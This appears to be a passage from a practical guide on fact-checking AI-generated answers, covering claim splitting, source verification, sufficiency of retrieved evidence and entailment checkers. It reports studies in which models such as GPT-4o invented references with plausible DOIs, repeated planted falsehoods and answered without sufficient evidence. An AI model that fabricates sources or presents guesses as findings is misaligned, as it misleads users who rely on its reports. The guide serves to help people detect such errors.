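The Harwood answer scores 25% if the stair-climbing claim fails and 50% if it passes. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators corrected a machine-made list of the facts in each biography, and other annotators checked those facts against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but the method is still used. Because human checking cost about $4 per biography, the team also built an automatic version in which language models split the biographies into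 facts and check them.

SAFE, a later method from 2024, added a step that rewrites each claim so that it can be understood on its own. *VERISCORE* (2024) introduced a method that extracts only verifiable claims, and reported that human raters found SAFE also extracted opinions and personal experiences.

Claimify, the method Metropolitansky and Larson built at Microsoft, adds a test for ambiguity. A language model first removes unverifiable sentences and parts of sentences. It then looks for words with an unclear reference and grammar that allows two readings, and judges whether readers with the question and the surrounding text would probably agree on one reading. If they wouldn't, Claimify drops the whole sentence. Otherwise it splits the clarified sentence into claims and puts any inferred context in square brackets, so that a reader can see what the model added. Microsoft's later system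 *VeriTrail*, which traces claims back through several stages of machine-written text, uses Claimify as its first step.

Dropping ambiguous sentences keeps bad claims off the list, but it also leaves those sentences unchecked. Claimify might well drop the sentence about stair-climbing, for example, and a reader should not take that to mean the sentence passed.

### How often the splitting itself goes wrong

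Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, using the same language model throughout. The second column of the table gives the share of extracted claims that follow from the answer. The third gives the share of verifiable details that the claims captured, and the fourth gives the share of unverifiable details that they left out. The last column gives the share of claims for which restoring the missing context changed the verdict, as a range across two search engines.

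| Method | Claims that follow from the answer | Verifiable details captured | Unverifiable details left out | Verdict changed by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 11.5–12.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 11.9–12.6% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 12.5–13.0% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 13.0–13.5% |

The better methods rarely invent claims outright, but omissions are more common. VeriScore missed over two fifths of the checkable details, and even Claimify missed about one in eight. Language models made most of these judgements, though they agreed well with the researchers on the samples reviewed by hand.

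The most persistent problem is lost context, which changed the verdict for roughly one claim in eight regardless of the splitting method. In one example, a podcast guest supports government regulation of electric vehicles, but the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A search could find that he opposes regulating healthcare, and the checker would then reject a claim that was right in context. The rate is probably lower when the passage is fixed in advance, since some verdicts changed only because adding the missing context to the claim brought up different search results.

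Benchmarks have the same fault. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected statements from 14 fact-checking datasets, and a language model judged about 42% of the statements ambiguous or impossible to verify as written. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", with nothing to show what "this" referred to.

### Whether finer splitting helps the check

Splitting makes each check easier but adds chances for error. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, express the trade-off as

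gain = A(pieces) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

Here A is the checker's accuracy on the pieces or on the whole text, e is the chance that a search error spoils the check of the whole, and E is the chance that errors in searching or splitting spoil the check of the pieces. If e is 5% and E is 15%, a weak checker whose accuracy rises from 60% on the whole to 75% on the pieces gains about 7 percentage points overall, while a strong one that improves only from 85% to 90% loses about 4.

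Their experiments fit this pattern. On single claims from Wikipedia, the weak checker AlignScore had a balanced accuracy of 54.8% without splitting and up to 56.9% with it. The stronger MiniCheck fell from 80.0% to between 71.1% and 76.8%, depending on the splitting method. In another experiment, the team built texts of one to nine sentences from chatbot answers and split each text into a set number of claims. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong passes and wrong flags. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 unsplit to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 unsplit to a peak of 0.73 with six claims, then fell to 0.62 with nine.

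Much of the loss comes from combining the verdicts. *MiniCheck* (2024) counted a split claim as supported only if every piece passed. If a checker correctly accepts 95% of supported pieces and its errors are independent, it will accept a fully supported sentence of four pieces only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's results in those tests and cost two to four times as much, so *MiniCheck* advises against it until it clearly improves accuracy. But that advice is about reaching a single verdict on the whole claim. Someone about to act on an answer usually wants to know which part is wrong, and checking the pieces separately helps with that even if the combined verdict is no better.

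The evidence paired with each claim also matters. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into smaller claims, and checked the split by hand. Annotators then judged each claim and marked the sentences in news articles that bore on it. A model judging the whole rumours had a balanced accuracy of 60.7%. With the smaller claims, the annotators' verdicts and the matching sentences, it reached 65.6%. With the same verdicts but all the evidence repeated after every claim, it reached only 61.2%. When a model had to supply the verdicts on the smaller claims itself, balanced accuracy was 64.3% with matched evidence and 44.1% with repeated evidence. So a reader who splits an answer should find the sentence in the source that bears on each claim, rather than check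 every claim against the whole document.

Results conflict on whether splitting helps with checking claims about numbers. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting raised F1 on numerical comparisons by 31.6%. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made checking numerical claims worse, mainly because some sub-questions were about side issues and misled the model's reasoning. How finely to split an answer probably depends on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trained a splitter on feedback from the checker it would be used with, and accuracy was 12 percentage points higher on average than with existing splitting methods.

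### What to check first

A reader with time for only one or two checks should start with the claims that would change the decision if they were false. For someone deciding whether to arrange exercise sessions, those are the claims about stairs and falls. The figure of 412 is the easiest to confirm, but it matters least to that decision.

Some evidence supports this order. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o falsify the most important detail in answers to thousands of questions. For questions with a single right answer, the ordinary FActScore, which is the share of all claims that are supported, fell only from 82.6% to 76.6% because dozens of harmless claims diluted the error. Among the claims that a model had labelled vital to the question, the supported share fell from 72.8% to 48.7%. Averaging over all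 claims can therefore hide a serious error, though these results don't show that important claims are wrong more often than others.

Numbers, names and dates are the next claims to check, though the evidence for this is thinner. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI's biographies, and in ten of them a number, date, name or similar detail directly contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. The sample is small, and biographies are full of such details, so they may not be unusually error-prone, but they are quick to look up. The lookup has to include what the number describes, because misreadings of the passages were far more common than fabrications in the system that Leung and colleagues studied.

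Min and colleagues also found more errors in the later parts of a biography, which is a reason to keep checking past the first paragraph. They found more errors in biographies of obscure people as well. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known subjects to 16% for the rarest.

Putting quotations and negations high on the list is a matter of judgement. A quotation is easy to check by searching for its exact words, and a wrong one attributes words to someone who never said them. A negation such as "Nobody fell" can reverse a source's meaning and can be refuted by a single counterexample.

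### Missing facts and conclusions that don't follow

Suppose a checker flags "Nobody fell during the sessions" and someone deletes the sentence. If they also delete the claim about a national recommendation and reword the stair-climbing figures, the sources support every remaining claim. But the answer no longer mentions falls, so a frail reader doesn't learn that eleven people fell while exercising.

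Checking claims one by one can't reveal what an answer leaves out, because a missing fact produces no claim. When Wanner and colleagues removed the key detail from answers instead of falsifying it, FActScore barely changed (82.8%, against 82.6% for the originals). In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten experts who assessed answers about scholarly papers noted some kind of incompleteness, and some omissions left an answer plausible but unusable.

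Simply asking a model whether anything is missing works badly. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of clinical notes from doctors' consultations that were identical except for one error. Eight versions of a model-based judge scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not make the judges usable.

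It helped to reverse the check by listing the facts in the consultation and then looking for each one in the note. The better of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. It still missed most of the notes with omissions, but a reader can do the same on a smaller scale by writing down which facts in the source bear on the decision before rereading the answer. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests whether a summary includes a chosen fact by altering that fact in the source and measuring how much the source's support for the summary changes. If the support barely changes, the summary probably left the fact out. This method still depends on someone choosing the right fact.

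A conclusion can also be unsupported when the passage supports every claim split from it. A careless split of "The exercise group did better because its sessions were supervised" gives "the exercise group did better" and "its sessions were supervised". The passage supports both, but the split has dropped the causal link, which the passage doesn't support because the trial never compared supervised with unsupervised exercise. Hu and colleagues include lost causal and comparative links among the typical errors of splitting. Listing the link as a separate claim, here "supervision caused the better result", allows it to be checked too.

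The advice set aside at the start, "So it is well worth arranging", also needs to be split into claims. It follows only if the nine-point difference is not due to chance, if the benefit outweighs the cost and the risk of falling, and if the reader resembles the people in the trial. None of these assumptions is in the answer, so a list of its claims would miss them. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* describes a method that could be used to find them. Its annotators broke political claims into yes-or-no questions, including questions about what a claim only implied.

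Automatic help with this last step is mostly limited to arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a program that uses a logic solver to test financial claims against filed accounts. The program accepted none of 600 incorrect claims. But the survey notes that a logically sound claim can still mislead when readers infer more from it than its premises support. The conclusion that a nine-point difference makes the sessions worth arranging is an inference of that kind, and the reader has to judge it.

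## Checking the source itself

Each claim on the reader's list needs a source, so the next step is to examine the one the answer cites. Comparing a claim with a passage is pointless if the source doesn't exist, if the retrieved passages don't contain an answer, or if the source is out of date or false. It makes sense to check first whether the source exists, since that usually takes a minute or two.

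### Whether the source exists

A model can write a complete reference to a work that doesn't exist. A reader can test a reference by opening its link or identifier. For a scholarly article, this is usually a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that works as a web address. The reader can then compare the title, authors, year and journal with an independent catalogue or record. PubMed covers medicine, WorldCat covers library books, and courts keep records of their own decisions.

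A working link doesn't prove that the cited work exists. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental disorders and looked up all 176 references. GPT-4o had invented 35 of them (20%). It supplied DOIs for 33 of those, and 21 of the DOIs opened a real article on an unrelated subject, so a reader who clicked the link without comparing titles could miss the fabrication.

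A wrong DOI doesn't prove that a work is invented. GPT-4o gave DOIs for 135 of the real works, and 51 of those DOIs were wrong. Those 51 made up 61% of its 84 wrong DOIs.

When the DOI fails, the reader has to search for the work. Linardon and colleagues looked for each reference in Google Scholar, then tried the full list of authors, then the full title. If that failed, they repeated the search in other databases, including PubMed and WorldCat. Finally, they went through the journal issue where the article should have appeared and searched the publisher's website. They accepted a work as real if its title and authors closely matched the reference, even if other details were wrong.

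| What the reader finds | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The link opens a work with the cited title and authors | The source exists | Read the relevant passage |
| The link opens something else, or the year or journal differs, but a register lists the title and authors | A real work with wrong details | Correct the details and read the work |
| The link is dead, but an archive or register has the page | A page that has moved, or that its publisher has withdrawn | Read the archived copy and find out why the page went |
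| No register lists the work, and it isn't in the journal issue | An invented work | Treat the claim as having no source |

Of the 176 references from GPT-4o, 35 were invented and 64 of the 141 real ones had at least one error, so 99 (56%) were either invented or wrong in some detail. An invented work provides no evidence. A wrong page number doesn't affect the evidence, but a wrong year can lead a reader to a different version of a report.

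How often a model invents references depends on the subject. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, which has an enormous literature, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. In a narrower review of digital treatments for binge eating, it invented 11 of 24. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers used plain requests without retrieval. But *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in neurocritical care, a small medical specialty, where 27% of the references from a GPT model and 50% of those from Grok did not match any real publication. Many of these false references had plausible authors and well-known journals, and clinicians could not have told them from real ones without looking them up.

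Newer models have not always done better. An earlier study, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, covered 636 references on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%, according to figures quoted by Linardon and colleagues. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4, although the topics were different.

Comparing references from several models can filter out many invented ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 references from ten models. Keeping only the references on which at least three models agreed raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. Real works tend to recur across models more than invented ones do, as they do across repeated answers from one model. The researchers also trained a program to spot invented references from their text alone, which is possible partly because they list fewer authors. It had an AUROC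 of 0.876, which fell to 0.834 on references from models not used in its training. Both methods could help a developer screen thousands of references, but someone with only three can check them more quickly and reliably by looking them up.

### Invented references in papers and court filings

Invented references also turn up in documents that people have signed and published. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. They first searched for each title in an index built from two large scholarly databases and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove items that weren't academic works and repair badly extracted titles, and searched for the rest in Google Scholar.

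Some references to real works still failed to match, as they had before chatbots existed. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its earlier level, rather than declaring particular references fake. They estimate that the four collections they studied would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025 if the trend up to August continued.

By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in law and the social sciences. Even the SSRN rate is about a tenth of the rate that Linardon and colleagues found in GPT-4o's output, presumably because authors choose many references themselves and catch some of the invented ones. A reference copied from a published paper is therefore much less likely to be invented than one taken directly from a chatbot.

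The usual safeguards miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the suspect references were still there after publication. The inventions are spread across many papers, with one or two in each, so a respectable-looking reference list is little evidence that any single entry is real. A famous author's name is no reassurance either, because invented references that named real researchers tended to name unusually productive and highly cited ones.

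Registers are also becoming less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists, and a growing number of these works do not exist. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if several papers consistently cited it, so their count would miss an invented title that had spread widely enough. The reader should therefore find the work itself, or at least its abstract on the publisher's site, rather than rely on a search result. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* discusses a similar problem that legal databases face with invented authorities that have entered the record.

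The best-known cases come from courts. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and doesn't think the total is high. The list includes only cases that courts noticed and wrote about, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

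The text of a source has to come from somewhere other than the model that supplied the reference. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one of the earliest cases, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned these, the lawyers submitted what appeared to be copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too.

The non-profit Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, runs a free tool for American case law called Citation Lookup, which opens the case a citation points to. A version for developers compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. Neither version checks whether the case supports the point it's cited for.

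### Whether the passages contain enough to answer

A real source on the right subject may still not contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a test for this. A question and a retrieved text have sufficient context if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the text. "Plausible" here means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place if the question is about someone's birthplace.

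Unlike the test for support, which starts from a claim, this test starts from the question. A reader can therefore apply it before looking at the model's answer, and without knowing the true one. The text fails if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Joren and colleagues give the example of asking which country Ali lives in. The text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient, because no train runs from Texas to Marseille.

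The Harwood passage is sufficient for some questions but not for others.

| Question | Sufficient? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many people fell during the exercise sessions? | Yes | The passage gives eleven |
| How many people were in the exercise group? | No | The passage gives only the total for both groups |
| Do national guidelines recommend the programme? | No | The passage contains nothing about guidelines |
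| Is supervised exercise worth arranging? | No | The passage omits costs, injuries and how easily chance could explain the difference |

The last of these is what the user asked, so the best available answer would report the stairs figures and the falls, then list what is missing.

The size of the exercise group is a more awkward case. It must be below 412, but it isn't necessarily about 206, because random assignment doesn't always produce equal groups. Joren and colleagues put such a passage in the same category as an irrelevant one. *CLADE* (2026) points out that a passage can narrow an answer without settling it. A model could reasonably reply "fewer than 412" here, but replying "206" would present a guess as a finding.

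To automate the test, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. Checking whether the text contained the known right answer matched on 81%, but that method can't be used in practice, when the right answer isn't known. They also ran the automatic test on a standard set of questions that require combining several facts, and found the passages insufficient for 55.4% of them.

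Models often answer even when the passages they are given are insufficient, and adding passages can make them less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages but 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is an improvement, because many of the passages did contain the answer. But *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites a measurement in which the share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% without passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones.

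The leading models in Joren and colleagues' tests still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. These answers often came from the models' training and sometimes from lucky guesses, which are more likely on yes-or-no questions. A system that declined whenever its passages were insufficient would lose these answers, so the researchers used both the sufficiency verdict and the model's stated confidence to decide when to decline. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10%. The approach suits someone who wants as many right answers as possible, but someone who has to show where a claim came from can't use an answer the passages don't support until they find another source for it.

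Those models date from 2024, and later systems decline more readily when evidence is missing. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested agents, which can search repeatedly before answering. The researchers took 400 questions from each of three sets and removed the passages that supported the answers. An agent with a conventional search tool declined 76.7% of the questions and gave wrong, unsupported answers to 12.8%. An agent that had to search for explicit combinations of words declined 82.8% and gave wrong, unsupported answers to 8.3%. Conventional search nearly always returns something on the topic. The researchers think the second agent's repeated failures to find the required words gave it a clearer sign that the evidence was absent.

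Instructions can make a model more likely to decline, even when it could have answered correctly. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), researchers told a model to answer only from the passages it received. Given true but off-topic passages, it declined in all 147 runs. It also declined to name the team Colin Kaepernick played for when the search missed the relevant page, although it answered correctly without any passages. Overall, it was about six percentage points less accurate with ordinary retrieved passages than with none, though the questions were about famous people and things, which favours answering from memory.

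The same instruction gave no protection against false passages, because the model had to rely on whatever it received. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests this weakness in small models. For each question, the researchers supplied passages that contained the answer, a mixture of useful and useless passages, passages on the topic without the answer, or a passage in which they had replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one. According to *CLADE*'s summary, telling the models to decline worked when the answer was missing but failed when the passage was misleading. A sufficiency test would not have helped, because Joren and colleagues deliberately left the truth of the passage out of their definition, so a passage with a plausible wrong answer passes.

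### Out-of-date sources

Suppose the Harwood team first posted its report as a preprint, and the retrieved passage comes from that version. Reviewers then found that one hospital had mixed up some of its records. The corrected report, published a year later, gives 57% for the exercise group and 55% for usual care, and lists fourteen falls instead of eleven.

The claim "At 12 months, 61% of the exercise group and 52% of the usual-care group could climb stairs unaided" is carefully worded. The preprint exists, and its DOI opens a page with the right title and authors. The passage contains enough to answer a question about stair-climbing and gives the same percentages as the claim. A citation after the sentence would point to the right document, and the model would probably give the same figures if asked ten times. The claim passes all these checks, but the benefit has shrunk from nine percentage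 points to two, leaving little reason to arrange the sessions.

The reader can't find the problem from the passage alone and has to look elsewhere. Preprint servers usually link to later versions, and journals attach correction and retraction notices to an article's page. Searching for the trial's name or registration number should also bring up the newer report. Checking takes a few minutes and could change the answer that a decision about surgery depends on.

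Lawyers have long handled the same problem with a citator, a database that records whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes rely on decisions that a court has set aside, and these errors are hard to see because the cases are real. Good commercial citators require a subscription, and Free Law Project is still building a free one. Most other fields have nothing as systematic, so readers have to do the search themselves.

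Outdated answers remain common on public matters too. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some presented old rules or figures as current. Tech Brew (2025) reported that chatbots in a 2025 study of news questions had trouble keeping up with new European leaders and the new pope. Several models in Full Fact's tests also gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A source can therefore be current and correct but wrong for the person asking, as a recommendation from another country would be in the Harwood answer.

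### Sources that disagree or copy one another

When retrieved sources contradict each other, a model may answer from one without mentioning the conflict. The reader can often spot this by opening a second source. If a news article about the Harwood trial reports no falls and the trial report lists eleven, the trial report is more reliable because its writers had the original records. If two official reports differ, their dates and any correction notice usually explain why.

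A chatbot's choice of sources can also hide a disagreement between sources. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, published an audit of six commercial chatbots answering questions about the day's news in several languages. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia was cited most often. For a question about events in India, for example, English-language sources may give different figures from local ones, and a reader who sees only the chatbot's links won't know that the figures differ.

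Counting pages can settle a disagreement only if their writers worked independently. Suppose three pages each have a 20% chance of being wrong about a fact. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If two of them copied the first, that chance is still 20%. Agreement among models was useful for finding invented references because each model tended to invent different ones, but copied pages repeat the same error, so their agreement adds almost no evidence.

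Machine-written text is easy to produce, which makes this worse. In June 2026, Techdirt described a site called News-USA Today that had quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, within two months. A chatbot that retrieved one of those articles could quote its invented expert accurately, and another site could then repeat the quotation. A reader can avoid passing it on by looking for the person on the organisation's own website.

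AI-generated false content now accounts for nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checks, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026). Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading or might do damage, so this figure doesn't measure how common such content is on the web as a whole.

Some pages are deliberately false. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims in circulation. In its August 2025 audit, the chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Axios reported in *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) that the rate had doubled in a year. During that year, developers had connected the chatbots to the web and made them decline fewer questions. Web search helped with some questions, but it also exposed the chatbots to pages that propagandists, including Russian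 ones, had planted for them to find. NewsGuard tested only claims it knew were false, so ordinary questions should produce far fewer errors of this kind.

Satire is deliberately false, but its writers expect readers to notice. The BBC and 22 other public media organisations found that chatbots often failed to tell satire from news, or opinion from fact, according to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*. A person who opens the page will often recognise satire at once from the site's name or its other headlines.

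### Full Fact's tests on circulating false claims

A trial that Full Fact began in February 2026 provides evidence on how chatbots handle unreliable sources. Before publishing each fact check, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim, then asked again after publication. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

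Many of the errors involved pictures. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted an AI-generated image of a broken aircraft window as real. Other errors involved text. When asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Checking that the linked articles existed would not have caught this error, and the articles may well have supported the claim.

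Publishing a fact check online often improved the models' answers. All the models that had been wrong about the aircraft window later gave the right answer, and some answers cited Full Fact's article. But two Gemini models still treated an AI-generated picture of the Earth as a real photograph from a space mission. Grok's answer no longer included a made-up quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but it wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

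OpenAI and Google object to how Full Fact set up the test. Full Fact used the developers' channel instead of the consumer apps, and its questions sometimes contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google also points out that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and says its public website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact checks were already online. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors.

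In the first hours of a story, most of what a search finds may repeat a false version of it, so anyone checking a new claim may learn more by waiting a day or two than by searching again.

Better sources can greatly improve a model's answers. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which models judged political claims with and without summaries of articles by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The best set-up reached an F1 score of 0.90 with the summaries, up from 0.27 without them. The summaries came from people who had already investigated such claims, so most of the checking was done before the model started. A reader can do the same on a smaller scale by finding the current version of the Harwood report, giving it to the model and asking the question again.

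## How a program tests a claim against a passage

Once a reader has a claim and a trustworthy source, a program can compare the two. The simplest programs count the words they share and cost almost nothing to run. The most expensive use one of the largest language models to check whether the source supports the claim, which costs about a cent per claim.

### Matching words and numbers

A word-matcher converts the claim and the passage to lower case, removes common words such as "the" and "during", and returns the share of the claim's remaining words that also appear in the passage. It ignores how the words relate to each other, so a single word can reverse the claim's meaning but barely change the score.

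In the Harwood answer, the false claim "Nobody fell during the Harwood trial's exercise sessions" has six words once common words are removed, and five of them (83%) are in the passage. The true claim that the trial randomised 412 adults scores only four out of five (80%), because the passage says "assigned at random" instead of "randomised". No cut-off can pass the true claim and reject the false one. Some lists of common words include "nobody", in which case the false claim would match perfectly.

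Comparing numbers is more useful, since it would catch an answer that gave 421 participants instead of 412. But it would miss an answer that swapped the two groups' results, because 52% and 61% both appear in the passage. It can also reject correct claims, for instance when the answer has "11" and the passage has "eleven", or when the answer rounds 1,000.3 to 1,000.

Hobbs and Hinson included a number comparison as a late step in their checker. In their test, it rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. The test had far more supported claims, and each figure is about 0.5% of its class. As a share of each class, the comparison therefore gained about as much as it lost.

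### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a model trained on pairs of texts labelled by people. Given a passage and a claim, it estimates the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

Many checkers merge "contradicts" and "neutral" into "unsupported". This is convenient, but it hides whether the source contradicts the claim or just doesn't mention it.

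Early attempts to check summaries this way worked poorly. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attributed this to a mismatch in length, because the classifiers had learned from single sentences but researchers were giving them whole documents. They instead split the document into sentences, scored each one against each sentence of the summary, and combined the scores. This method reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections of summaries, 5 points better than earlier work.

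For a claim c and a document cut into pieces d₁ to dₙ, a common way to combine the scores is to take the highest:

score(c) = max over j of P(dⱼ entails c)

Using the highest score makes sense because one supporting piece is enough. Suppose the three sentences of the Harwood passage score 0.96, 0.02 and 0.01 for the claim about 412 adults. Their mean is 0.33, which would fail the claim. Each further sentence about something else would lower the mean but leave the maximum at 0.96. To score a whole summary, *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (2022) averages these maximum scores across the summary's sentences.

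Taking the maximum sentence score fails when a claim combines facts from two sentences. In "After knee replacement, 61% of the exercise group could climb stairs unaided", the operation comes from the first sentence of the passage and the percentage from the second. Neither sentence alone entails the claim, so both may score low.

Long documents bring the opposite risk, because each extra piece adds another chance of a mistaken high score. If a classifier wrongly accepts an unsupported claim on 1% of pieces, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept that claim on at least one piece of a 50-piece document 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A high score from one piece also outweighs a contradiction in another, such as a correction at the end of a report.

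Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Context*, describe a commercial checker from the company Deepchecks that limits these problems by searching for evidence first:

1. It splits the answer into claims of up to 60 tokens.
2. A small classifier discards greetings, titles and other text that states no facts.
3. The program cuts the source into pieces short enough for several to fit beside a claim in 512 tokens, the most its classifier accepts.
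4. It retrieves the pieces most relevant to each claim.
5. The classifier scores the claim against each of those pieces.
6. The program combines the scores, giving more weight to negative results.

If the search misses the right piece, a supported claim will fail the check. Gerner and colleagues tested the checker on RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers from six language models in which people marked the unsupported words. The current version had an F1 score of 0.83 overall but 0.72 on text written from structured data. They attribute the lower score partly to the difficulty of splitting formatted data. A split between a table's header and its rows, for instance, leaves numbers without labels.

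### MiniCheck and its manufactured errors

*MiniCheck* trains a small model on claims that must be checked against several sentences. It gives the example of a broadcast discussion about flight delays. One speaker reports that airlines blame both weather and labour problems, and another accepts the weather excuse but not the labour one. A model summarized this as experts disagreeing with the airlines about both. To catch the error, a checker has to separate the two excuses and combine what the two speakers said.

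Real errors of this kind are expensive to collect and label, so the developers manufactured them in two ways. One started from claims that people had written:

1. GPT-3.5 split each claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 wrote a document containing all these sentences, which the developers paired with the claim as a supported example.
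4. GPT-4 then wrote the document again with one sentence left out. If the fact no longer followed from what remained, the pair became an unsupported example.

For example, the claim that more people could climb stairs after exercise than after usual care might rest on two sentences, one giving 61% for the exercise group and the other giving 52% for the usual-care group. Without the second sentence, the document still contains most of the claim's words but no longer supports the comparison. A model trained on many such near-identical pairs can't succeed by matching words.

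The other method started from real documents, so that the training texts would resemble those the checker would be used on. GPT-4 summarised parts of each document in single sentences. The developers then deleted sentences from the originals one at a time and had the facts in each summary relabelled. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment collection.

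The resulting model takes a document and a claim and returns a score. The claim passes if the score is above 0.5. If there are several documents, the highest score is used. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 in computing time, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

MiniCheck outputs verdicts without explanations, and it is still weak at longer chains of reasoning. Seo and colleagues compared a later version with 7 billion parameters to OpenAI's o1. MiniCheck's F1 was more than 15 points lower on claims about tables and other complex formats, and more than 10 points lower on claims that combined facts from several Wikipedia articles. Training a similar model on 25,200 synthetic examples of multi-step claims raised its F1 on the Wikipedia claims from 75.6 to 81.0.

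### General models as judges

A general language model can do the same job without special training. A program inserts the passage and the claim into a fixed set of instructions, sends them to the model and converts the reply into a verdict. The instructions must specify what counts as evidence, how strict to be, how to treat partial support and what form the reply should take.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) includes a short example prompt that tells the model to use only the supplied evidence and to pass a claim only if the evidence states or directly entails every important part. The prompt lists grounds for rejection: missing or contradicted information, wrong numbers, dates or names, claims that are too broad, and added causes or details. The model must reply with a single word.

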